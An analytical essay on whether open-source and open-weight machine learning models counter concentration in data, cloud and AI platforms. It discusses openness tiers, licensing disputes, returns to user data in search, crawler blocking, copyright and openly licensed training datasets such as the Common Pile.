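# Open-source machine learning as a counterweight to concentrated data and AI platforms

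## What "open" means in machine learning and where concentration arises

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The resulting model can answer a question, draft a letter or label an image. Open-source machine learning is the practice of publishing models, and sometimes the data and code behind them, so that other people can run and change them. Competition authorities and governments are interested in it because the most capable models need more data and computing power than most firms can gather, and many of the companies that have both sell access to their models without providing copies. Advocates see open models as a counterweight to those companies. Whether they are right depends largely on what developers publish, because "open" can mean several different things.

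### From raw data to a product

A developer starts by collecting data, which for a language model is mostly text. Almost every open project relies heavily on pages scraped from the web. The think tank Open Future explains in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) that openly licensed material is too scarce and too uniform to train a large model. The developer then filters the text and splits it into tokens, units about as long as a short word.

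Computing power comes next. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), traces its supply from chip makers to data centre operators and then to cloud companies, which sell access to the machines. The main chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for video games. It suits training because it does many calculations at once.

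During training, a program runs the examples through the model and adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's output comes close to what the examples contain. The weights fit in a file. Anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without the original data or data centre. They can also train it further on a smaller dataset, such as a law firm's old contracts. Practitioners call this fine-tuning, and the changed model a derivative.

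Inference is running a finished model to get an answer. Small models fit on a phone, but Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the analyst firm RedMonk says users are very unlikely to run it on their own machines. Somebody has to host such a model and sell its answers through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests and receive replies. A developer that keeps the weights private does this itself or picks a partner, but if it publishes them, any company with servers can become an inference provider for the model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* says this benefits Moonshot because other people's data centres become part of its distribution system.

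The deployer is the last firm in the chain. It builds a product on a model, usually one that another firm trained. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) model this relationship as a game between one provider and two competing deployers. The deployers pay the provider for inference and for fine-tuning on their own proprietary data. The quality of the final product therefore depends partly on the deployer's data, even though the computation runs on the provider's machines.

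### Degrees of openness

In Paris, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, approved a non-binding shared vocabulary that sorts published models into four tiers. It is more precise than the everyday use of "open". Closed models, which customers can use only through an API, fall below all four tiers.

A five-person company that wants to sell software for drafting insurance claims could use a closed model, paying by the token, and have a product quickly without running its own servers. But the model's developer sets the price and decides when to retire the model. The company can fine-tune the model on its own claims only if the developer offers fine-tuning, and only on the developer's terms.

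In the lowest of the G7 tiers, "Weights Available AI", the developer publishes the weights and the code to run them under a licence that restricts their use. The company can now download the model, keep its clients' files in-house and choose where to run it. The restrictions vary by licence. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Meta's licence for its Llama models limits commercial use above certain user thresholds and forbids using the models to train competing ones. The first restriction will not affect a five-person firm until it is very successful, but the second closes off one route to competing with Meta. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that such custom licences are unfamiliar and difficult to interpret, which is a problem for a firm without lawyers.

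One tier up, "Open Weights AI" models carry a standard open-source licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, that permits any use. The company could now sell its derivative or become an inference provider. These licences rest on copyright, and courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, so some legal doubt remains. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published OpenMDW 1.1, a model licence that also grants patent, database and trade secret rights. Anyone who sues on the ground that the model infringes a patent or copyright loses those rights, including a publisher that sues because its books may be in the training data.

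A tier describes a release rather than a company. RedMonk reports that Alibaba released a version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model with 27 billion weights under Apache 2.0 and the version with 2.4 trillion under a commercially restrictive licence.

"Open Source AI" adds the training code and the training data, though the developer may provide a detailed description of the data instead if sharing it is legally or technically impossible. "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires the data itself in every case. With a model of this kind, the insurance company could check whether the training data included any claim forms, remove a source that a client objects to, and retrain the model from scratch. It would still have to pay for the computing power, which few companies of its size could afford for a large model.

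Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* quantifies the same idea by giving a model up to three points on each of six components: access to the weights, their licence, access to the data, its licence, disclosure of the training method, and the licence for the training code. A closed model with an ordinary API and no disclosures gets 2 points out of 18, or about 11 on the index's scale of 100. A model with freely licensed weights and nothing else gets 6 points, or 33. The other 12 points are for the data, training method and training code, which most developers of open-weight models hold back.

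### The dispute over training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998 that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has the best claim to define "open source". On October 28, 2024, it announced a separate definition for AI, which requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it (Open Source Initiative, 2024). The freedom to modify is of little use without the right materials, so the definition also requires what it calls the preferred form for making modifications. That form is the source code for ordinary software, and for machine learning it is the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "Data Information".

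Data Information, the contested part, must be detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and filtered the material. It must also list the public data and where to find it, and the data that third parties supply, including for a fee. In its answers to common questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative adds that a developer must share data that is already open. Data such as medical records may stay private, provided the description would let a hospital assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients' records.

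The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes cases where requiring open-source developers to publish their training data would be difficult or have odd results. The Pile, a large public dataset used to train the Pythia models, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement, yet it appears to be legal to share in Japan. Under a strict rule, Pythia might count as open source only in Japan. Federated learning protects privacy by training on data that stays where it is, so it never produces a dataset that anyone could publish. The OSI also argues that a rule obliging only open developers to publish would put them at a disadvantage to closed developers, who have probably trained on the same legally doubtful material but are much harder to sue because they disclose nothing.

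Critics replied that the OSI had given up the most important requirement, access to training data. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends users' rights in software, Kühn (2024) objected that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training data. He blamed the OSI for deciding that a definition would be pointless if no existing system could meet it, which in his view gave too much weight to companies that stood to gain from the label. According to FOSS Force (2025), the Free Software Foundation is firmer and will not call a machine learning application free unless all its training data is also free. Kühn is less sure: he considers freely licensed public data the ideal but allows that some compromise may be acceptable, and he wanted the OSI to publish recommendations until people understood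 the field better.

Much of the disagreement is about whether openness is meant to let people modify a model or reproduce it. The OSI is right that people who adapt a model rarely need the original data, because they fine-tune the weights. I think Open Future is also right that training data is the closest thing a model has to source code.

The difference matters for competition because a deployer needs only the weights, while a firm that hopes to train a rival model needs the data or a way to get it, and a list of paid sources does not make them affordable. The G7 tiers moved some way towards the critics' position. The Open Source Initiative, which helped draft the tiers, notes that they excuse a developer from publishing data only where publication is legally or technically impossible.

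Hardly any prominent model meets either standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, checked in August 2026, and none came with the data recipe that the OSI definition requires. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* found a similar result among 68 models. It classed 28 as closed, 20 as Weights Available and 20 as Open Weights, with none in the two upper tiers. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, arguably came closest, releasing some of its training code but not the full pipeline.

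Some models are fully open. OLMo, from the research institute AI2, and Pythia, from the non-profit EleutherAI, both passed when OSI volunteers tested the definition in 2024, and Mozilla mentions a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. RedMonk left OLMo and Pythia out of its sample because they were not particularly competitive with the others. So the commercial evidence on "open" AI is mostly about open-weight models, whatever their developers call them. The European Union's AI Act has its own legal definition, which also does not require public training data.

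### Where concentration arises

A company can hold power over others in this chain by controlling data or services that they cannot easily do without. Data monopolisation is exclusive control of data that rivals need, such as content licensed exclusively from a publisher or records a firm collects from its own users. Platform concentration is dependence on a few suppliers of models, cloud computing or distribution (the app stores, operating systems and office software through which products reach customers). A 2026 OECD policy brief separates the two, listing gatekeeping and exclusive access to high-quality datasets as risks in the data layer, and bundling, default settings and switching costs as risks in the cloud and application layers.

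The same companies often appear on both lists. According to Computer Weekly's *CMA set to tackle interconnected web of strategic AI partnerships*, the British competition authority said in 2024 that Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia had strong positions in both the inputs to large models and the routes to market. The authority also counted more than 90 partnerships and investments among them and other developers. The two problems still call for different remedies, because sharing a dataset doesn't lower the price of chips and releasing a model doesn't give anyone access to a competitor's customer records.

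Concentration also varies a great deal between layers. The OECD cites figures showing that in 2023 three companies had 74 percent of the world cloud market and Nvidia had 90 percent of the GPU market. The brief finds more movement among developers of language models, whose number rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. The count doesn't measure their size, though, so one of the 47 could still have nearly all the customers.

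Economists therefore often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which squares each firm's market share and adds up the squares:

$$HHI = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

If three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 points, or 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the shares are written as fractions. A monopoly scores 10,000 points, and *n* firms of equal size score 10,000 divided by *n*, so 3,800 points corresponds to about 2.6 equal firms. Squaring the shares gives larger firms disproportionate weight. If a newcomer took 20 percentage points from the leader, leaving shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, the index would drop to 2,600.

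Open models make it less obvious whose market share to count. Suppose every customer in a market used the same open-weight model, and five inference providers each served a fifth of them. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be 10,000 if calculated by developer but 2,000 if calculated by provider. If all five providers rented their servers from one cloud company, the index for the cloud layer would also be 10,000.

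### A weak and a strong form of the claim

People who defend open models as a counterweight often switch between a weak and a strong version of the claim. The weak version is that open models lower prices and widen choice. The strong version is that they disperse economic power, so that fewer firms depend on the largest companies and more of the profit and control lies outside them.

The OECD brief supports something close to the weak form. It says that open-source development lowers entry costs, puts pressure on incumbents' prices and reduces dependence on a handful of providers, but warns that it can also create ecosystems and bundles that favour a few companies. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, argues for both forms. Its announcement of the July 2026 edition of its report says that costs have fallen by up to 50 times in three years, and urges readers to own their AI infrastructure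 rather than rent it. In the announcement, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says the issue is now "who has the power to shape, audit, and improve" the models.

Lower prices and a longer list of suppliers would be good evidence for the weak form, if open models caused them. For the strong form to hold, market shares, profits or bargaining power would have to move away from the largest firms, in chips, cloud and distribution as well as in models. The insurance start-up might switch to an open-weight model, cut its bill in half and still pay the rest to the same cloud company. Conversely, a public agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers may pay more for each answer than an API would cost, but the model's developer can no longer raise the agency's price or switch the model off.

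## How data becomes a source of market power

Data gives a company power over its rivals only if it improves a product in a way that customers care about and competitors have no other way to get the same improvement. In *Layered Data Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) distinguishes between having a dataset, controlling who else gets data, and running a product that keeps generating more of it. Radsch argues that market power lies increasingly in shaping future data and access to it, and uses Google Search as the main case. Economists have also studied search engines in much of their work measuring the value of data.

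### The feedback loop

In a data feedback loop, a company uses data from its users to improve its product, and the better product attracts more users, who supply more data. When someone using a search engine skips the first two results and clicks on the third, the company stores the click and ranks that page higher for the next person with the same query. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) describes the same loop in AI products and says it can give early leaders a major advantage.

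The loop breaks down if more data stops improving the product or if customers don't respond to the improvement. A learning curve is a common way to approximate the effect of data on quality:

$$\text{error} = a \cdot n^{-b} + c$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and *a* is the reducible error, the part above *c*, at the first example. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the reducible error falls as examples accumulate. Suppose an entrant has the same algorithm as the market leader but one tenth of the data. Its reducible error is 10<sup>b</sup> times the leader's, which is twice as much if *b* is 0.3 but only 1.26 times as much if *b* is 0.1.

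A low *b* keeps the entrant close behind, but it also means that narrowing the gap takes much more data. Halving the reducible error takes about ten times as much data if *b* is 0.3 and 1,024 times as much if *b* is 0.1.

The ratio also doesn't show whether customers would notice the difference. If the leader gets one answer in 10,000 wrong and the entrant gets two, few people will switch search engines, but they might care a great deal if the product were a car's collision warning system. Hagiu and Wright make this point about driver assistance in *Is knowledge power?*, where going from 99 to 99.99 percent accuracy takes far more data than reaching 90 percent and can be worth much more.

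### Measured returns to data

Bajari and colleagues studied Amazon's retail forecasts in 2019 and found little sign that size gave the company a special advantage. The forecasts improved as the system observed a product for longer, but by less and less, and observing more products in the same category made no noticeable difference. On that evidence, a shop with a long sales history for a few products would lose little forecast accuracy by not having Amazon's range.

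Search is different because so many queries are rare. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, which kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the data. Cliqz ran 5,000 queries at twelve levels of data, from all its click records down to 0.1 percent of them. It scaled down the number of past clicks on each page, so a page with ten clicks had one at the 10 percent level and none at 1 percent. Human assessors then rated the results for 493 of the queries without knowing which search engine had produced them.

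For popular queries, quality levelled off at about 20 percent of Cliqz's data, and the assessors liked Cliqz's results about as much as Google's. For rare queries, quality was still rising when all the data was used, and Cliqz did much worse than Google. In effect, the relevant sample size is the amount of data on each query. Rare queries, each entered about once a week on average, made up 74 percent of the traffic. The experiment doesn't show whether Google's data would have been enough for Cliqz to match Google. Cliqz announced its closure shortly after the experiment.

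Lei, Chen and Sen (2024) measured what a smaller search engine loses without the market leader's data. They worked with a Chinese company that used the leader's API to help suggest completions as people typed. Over 108 days, they randomly assigned more than 2.3 million users to a version with or without this access. The click-through rate on suggestions was 4.6 percent lower without it.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about data in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. Using Microsoft's internal logs, they estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, though they call this analysis speculative because it needs strong assumptions. They also ran an experiment with 2,354 people, partly to test how much users respond to quality. For some Google users they had paid to try Bing, a browser extension reversed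 the order of Bing's results. These users thought less of Bing, but its market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The margin of error allows a fall of up to 9 points.

Familiarity seems to have mattered more. A third of the Google users who were paid to use Bing for two weeks chose to stay with it. Three of the study's five authors have worked at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation.

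These results can be reconciled because Cliqz had little data on most queries, while Bing already had enough that additional data helped it less. A data advantage probably does more to stop small search engines from growing than to protect Google from Microsoft.

### Learning across users and learning about one user

*Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of learning from customers. In across-user learning, one customer's data improves the product for others, while in within-user learning it improves the product only for that customer. For example, if a claims handler corrects a drafting assistant that has misread a standard policy clause, the correction could help every insurer, but changing the greeting to suit her employer's house style helps only her employer.

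Within-user and across-user learning protect a company in different ways. An assistant that has learned an insurer's house style is a nuisance to replace, because the claims handler would have to teach the next one. But that learning is no use to an insurer that has never used either product, so a rival can compete for that insurer on equal terms. Across-user learning does help a company win new customers, because they get a better product from the first day, but it doesn't stop them from switching if something better comes along. A company with both kinds of learning is the hardest to displace.

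*Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) explains that data usually locks customers in less than an ordinary network effect does. People join a social network because their friends are on it, so a competitor has to attract the friends too. People choose a spam filter without caring who else uses it, so a competitor can buy data or write a better algorithm instead of first finding millions of customers.

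In one formal model of competition between companies that learn from customer data, the company that can create the most value wins even if it starts with less data. It has more to learn from each new customer, so it is willing to lose money at first to attract them. But if switching is costly and customers expect everyone else to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay, even though they would be better off moving together. Within-user learning, in which a product improves for each customer by learning from that customer's own data, creates this kind of switching cost.

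Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) are more pessimistic about entry. In their model, user data makes innovation cheaper, so a dominant company can copy an entrant's improvement at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors who foresee this won't fund the entrant. An entrant's chances therefore depend largely on whether it can finance its early losses and whether its improvements are hard to copy.

Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of learning reinforce each other. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, studied search logs from Yahoo. An earlier draft, *Data Network Effects* (2019), describes the data as about 80 million searches by 29 million users in July 2010. The study measured quality by how often a user's last click was on the top result. For queries that started at 25 percent and received 10,000 searches during the month, this score rose by about 8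 percentage points if Yahoo had longer histories of the people searching, but by only 4.8 points if it had shorter ones. A click is more informative when the search engine has a record of what else that person has clicked on.

If so, studies that count only users understate the advantage of a company that also knows a lot about each one. However, the Yahoo data is old, and queries that attract frequent searchers may differ in other ways. Chiou and Tucker (2017) studied a change in how long search engines kept user data and found no sign that shorter retention harmed search results.

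For language models, the most useful data may be what people say after a bad answer. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took 1,000 examples from open collections of real chats and had two models revise the answers, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the complaint and 70 percent without it, and the smaller one in 53 and 26 percent. Another model classified only 48 percent of the complaints as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Many others were matters of taste, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then wanted it vegan. So roughly half of this feedback could help improve answers for other users, and much of the rest is useful mainly for personalisation.

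The models in this experiment revised individual answers and did not train on the feedback, so the gains don't measure how much better a model would become for its next user. An automated judge counted the fixes in the real chats, and human annotators agreed with it only weakly. A strong model asked to choose between the larger model's two revisions chose correctly just 34 percent of the time when only the one using feedback had fixed the problem. This result may matter more for competition, because a developer with few users may rely on models to grade its model and miss faults that users would have pointed out.

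Open weights change who collects this feedback. If an insurance start-up uses a closed model, its corrections pass through the developer's servers, although the contract may forbid the developer to train on them. If it runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it keeps the corrections, and the developer learns nothing from them. Publishing weights therefore reduces the feedback that incumbents receive, but it also deprives open developers of feedback they could use to improve their models.

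### Exclusive records

Some companies already hold useful data from businesses that had little to do with language models. Google has YouTube's videos, and Meta has the posts on Facebook and Instagram. Corrigan reports that Google is building health tools with data from Fitbit, its fitness tracker company, and that Amazon is doing the same with data from One Medical, its clinic chain. Companies can also buy another firm for its data. In each case, the company can tune a model on material that competitors can't collect quickly at any price.

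A company that shares its data can still use the terms of access against a competitor. Microsoft sells other search engines access to Bing through an API. It raised the price shortly after announcing that it would build OpenAI's models into Bing, and shortly before DuckDuckGo, an API customer, launched its own generative search product. Corrigan cites this as potentially anti-competitive conduct, though the timing alone doesn't establish Microsoft's motive.

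The advantage disappears if the records are the wrong kind or a good substitute exists. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up unrelated to Elon Musk's company of the same name, which built an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Google had enormous numbers of emails and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder pointed out that none of them showed a person negotiating with a software agent. Google would have had to collect that data from scratch like anyone else.

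A company's lead from user data can shrink when competitors find a substitute for that data, as happened in speech recognition. The software once had to learn each speaker's voice, and Nuance's Dragon program improved the more a person used it. Then developers trained better algorithms on existing databases, and many companies could offer speech recognition that worked for almost anyone. Competitors have no such substitute for TikTok's record of what its users like to watch.

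In their use of data, general language models have so far been more like speech recognition than TikTok. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, notes that many leading models were trained on publicly available data. Public data is a weaker barrier to entry than proprietary data, but only while newcomers can still collect it.

### Websites that turn crawlers away

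Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find. A website can list unwanted crawlers in a public file called robots.txt, forbid the use of its pages in its terms of service, or block crawlers outright. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets. It found that in a single year websites had put more than 5 percent of the text in C4, a widely used public dataset, entirely off limits. Among the dataset's most actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28 percent.

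When websites block crawlers, companies that crawled them earlier benefit because they keep the copies they already have. A publisher that depends on search traffic also has more reason to allow Google's crawler than a start-up's. Newcomers lose most on news, technical forums and other material that goes out of date, and less on subjects such as grammar or ancient history, for which developers can use older copies in shared datasets.

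A robots.txt listing is also only a request. Developers who ignore it have more text to train on than those who respect it, though they may face lawsuits later. Open developers have particular reason to comply, since anyone can inspect the datasets they publish.

### Licences and copyright

Some websites that block crawlers will sell the same material. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google had agreed to pay about $60 million a year for content from Reddit, a discussion site. That is around 0.02 percent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, but more than most start-ups raise in total. A licence gives the buyer a reliable supply with less legal risk, and an exclusive licence also prevents competitors from buying the same material.

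Whether developers need such licences depends on copyright law, which American courts have not settled. The main defence is fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Two California judges accepted it for AI companies in June 2025, although one said that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the defence for ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, an established competitor. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it remains unclear whether fair use covers training generative models (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026).

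In the ROSS case, copyright protected an incumbent from a start-up that wanted to compete directly. The Anthropic settlement concerned pirated copies, so it doesn't mean that a start-up must pay $1.5 billion to train on books it has bought. But a company with little money may not survive a mistake that Anthropic could pay for, so legal uncertainty favours rich companies even before a court rules.

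Some opponents of paid licensing argue that it would leave only a few companies able to train large models. Creators can reply that they are owed payment whatever the effect on competition, just as a start-up has to pay for its electricity. Both have a point, but most of the harm to entrants comes from how sellers design the licences. A flat fee of $60 million is a far greater burden for a start-up than for Google. A fee set as a share of revenue would avoid this problem, and because many companies can use the same text at once, a publisher could offer those terms to small developers and still sell to large ones. Exclusive licences are worse than flat fees because entrants can't get the material at any price. Even with fair terms, a small company would struggle to negotiate with thousands of publishers, so some form of collective licensing would probably be necessary.

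Creators also have a reason to want more competition among AI developers. In the economic model in *Market Design for AI* (2026), buyers with market power pay too little for content, and the most original creators leave the market. The remaining creators rely more and more on AI, so their work shares the same biases, and the next AI model trains on that work. The paper proves that even an infinite supply of this correlated material can't raise the AI model's precision above a fixed ceiling.

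A simple average shows why. Suppose each source has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of ρ. The average of *n* sources then has a variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

which never falls below ρσ². If ρ is 0.2, a million sources are no better than five independent ones. Free scraping may therefore make entry cheaper today and leave everyone with worse data later. The paper doesn't think ordinary copyright would solve this, because creators with stronger rights would still face buyers with the power to underpay them.

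### Models built without a dominant platform

DeepSeek and Moonshot are strong counterexamples to the claim that data keeps newcomers out. Neither Chinese company had a search engine or social network on the scale of Google's or Meta's, yet both built models close to the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 rivalled American models on some benchmarks in early 2025. According to Corrigan, DeepSeek reportedly trained it partly on synthetic data, which is data generated by a model. A company evidently does not need a dominant consumer platform to train a very capable general model.

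Data can still matter in other ways. Synthetic data can come from a competitor's model, which makes a developer dependent on that competitor, and Corrigan considers it unclear whether such data can fully replace human labelling. Both companies were also able to draw on years of web text that publishers had left open. Having a good general model doesn't give a company the click logs that help a search engine answer rare queries, or a clinic's patient records.

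Open-weight models partly reduce the data disadvantage of new entrants. A start-up that downloads one gets much of the benefit of its training text without having to crawl or license that text. To improve the model for its own customers, the start-up still needs data from them, so it has to win some customers first.

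## How shared datasets are built and what they can replace

A company training its own model can save a lot of work by starting from a shared dataset. Some consist of ordinary web pages. Others contain only public-domain or openly licensed text, which makes them legally safer but much smaller.

### Collecting text and checking licences

Common Crawl, a non-profit, has published snapshots of the web since 2007. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts its archive at more than 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, but crawling the web takes money and expertise, so many other developers start from Common Crawl.

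Anyone can download the pages, but Common Crawl doesn't own them and can't license them. The same is true of people who make datasets from its archive. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one such dataset, a collection of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, released under an open licence. The licence covers the collection as a whole, but the author of each page keeps the copyright in that page. A start-up that trains on FineWeb therefore faces much the same unsettled copyright law as one that crawled the pages itself.

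Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) built *The Common Pile v0.1* to avoid that risk. They gathered about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, software and old books. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, so they excluded works whose licences forbid commercial use.

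Establishing a text's licence was often harder than finding the text. People sometimes repost copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant, which the researchers call licence laundering. This is common on YouTube, so the team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish their own speech and transcribed over 470,000 hours of it. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, then manually checked the 1,000 largest domains. Only 537 passed, because a marker may apply only to a photograph on the page.

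*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is about the same size but covers more languages. It contains about 2 trillion tokens, mostly in the public domain, from government archives, libraries, scientific papers, software and sites such as Wikipedia. Some of the papers may not be openly licensed, because their licence information comes from OpenAlex, a catalogue that Kandpal and colleagues rejected as unreliable. Common Corpus has little in common with web datasets. A comparison with FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains found an overlap of less than 2 percent of pages.

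### Filtering and removing duplicates

Raw web text is full of menus, adverts and gibberish, which make a model trained on it worse. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues extracted the main text from 96 snapshots of the web and blocked adult sites. They then kept pages that a classifier recognised as English and removed those with too much repetition, which left about 36 trillion tokens.

They then looked for near-duplicates with a technique called MinHash. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words, converts every run into a number and records the smallest. If *s* is the share of all the distinct runs in two documents that appear in both, then *s* is also the probability that their smallest numbers match. FineWeb repeats this with 112 different conversions, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and counts two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group.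 The probability of that is

$$1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

which is about 5 percent for documents that share half their runs, 77 percent for those that share three quarters, and more than 99.9 percent for those that share nine tenths.

Removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots cut the dataset to 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models trained on it. In a snapshot from 2013, the process kept a tenth of the text, and that tenth was worse than what it removed. Good pages probably stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots, so reducing them to one copy gave the remaining junk a larger share. The team got better results by removing duplicates within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and further filters cut that to 15 trillion. They trained more than 70 small models to test these choices, using about 80,000 GPU hours. Companies often keep such findings secret,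 so the published recipe is almost as useful to a newcomer as the text.

Openly licensed text needs different cleaning. Filtering reduced the Common Pile from 7,558 to 1,838 gigabytes, mainly because the team removed about 95 percent of the code. Common Corpus includes millions of scanned pages, so Langlais and colleagues had to train models to find and correct scanning errors. They trained another model to detect the offensive language common in old newspapers. They also replaced phone numbers and other personal details with invented ones. Their software initially detected phone numbers in 55 to 60 percent of the texts that contained them, and extra rules raised this to 85 percent.

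### Documentation, hosting and removal

Good documentation records where each text came from and on what terms, so that users can drop anything unsuitable. Without it, mistakes pass from one dataset to the next. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, reports that a Tamil translation of a well-known instruction dataset is licensed for commercial use, although the licence of the English original forbids it.

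Finished datasets are usually hosted on Hugging Face. One Danish project trained on 161 datasets, of which 159 were freely available there. A host can take a dataset down quickly after a complaint, leaving projects that rely on it without their material. Copyright complaints led to the removal of Books3, a collection of books that many developers had trained on, and MATH, a widely used mathematics test. The makers of LAION, an image dataset, withdrew it when researchers found child sexual abuse material in it, then republished it without the suspected images.

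A takedown stops new downloads but leaves existing copies and trained models in place, so it favours developers who came early, as a website does when it starts blocking crawlers. Careful licence checks should make copyright complaints against the Common Pile rarer but can't rule them out, since some copyrighted text reposted under a false open licence has probably passed the checks.

### The Common Pile experiment

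Kandpal and colleagues first compared datasets by training identical models, each with 1.7 billion weights, on 28 billion tokens from each dataset. The model trained on the filtered Common Pile averaged 40.8 percent on seven tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 37.6 percent for Common Corpus and 39.6 percent for the original Pile, which includes unlicensed text. FineWeb scored highest, at 43.7 percent. *The Common Pile v0.1*, published by the non-profit EleutherAI, attributes this lead to FineWeb's size, because its makers had far more text to choose from and could discard more of it.

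The team then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion weights each. Patents make up more than a third of the filtered text but read unlike ordinary prose, so the researchers used only a quarter of them and repeated better sources up to six times. The first model trained once on the resulting mixture of 1 trillion tokens, and the second trained on it twice. The researchers compared both with models of similar size that other developers had trained on as many tokens of unlicensed text. The table gives percentages, and the average covers eleven tests, three of which are also shown separately.

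| Model | Training tokens | Average | Exam questions (MMLU) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 trillion | 48.6 | 27.8 | 70.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| StableLM | 1 trillion | 54.0 | 45.2 | 75.6 | 23.1 |
| MPT | 1 trillion | 54.3 | 30.2 | 77.6 | 27.3 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 40.3 | 72.6 | 27.6 |
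| **Comma** | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 trillion | 51.6 | 28.2 | 73.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| **Comma** | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma's average depends heavily on its programming scores, which benefit from plentiful openly licensed material. Without the two programming tests, the first Comma model averages 58.9, slightly below Llama 1 at 59.9. It is weak on everyday situations, probably because people don't put things like personal blogs and writing about hobbies or sport under open licences.

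The experiment is good evidence that a developer with a small budget loses little by using only openly licensed text. But the models that Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024 and were small even then, so they are roughly three years behind the frontier. The best open-weight models, whose developers mostly don't publish their data, trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Mozilla's estimate. Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, is far ahead of Comma, and Kimi K3 has 400 times as many weights.

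Nobody has shown that openly licensed text would be enough to train a model of that size. At the ratio of bytes to tokens in Comma's training mixture, the filtered Common Pile contains about 460 billion distinct tokens, roughly 3% as many as FineWeb. Training for the second Comma model already went through some sources as many as 16 times, and each repetition helps less. The supply of openly licensed text is growing, since around half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but there is less of it outside English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) describes the largest openly licensed German collection, which has 154.56 billion tokens.

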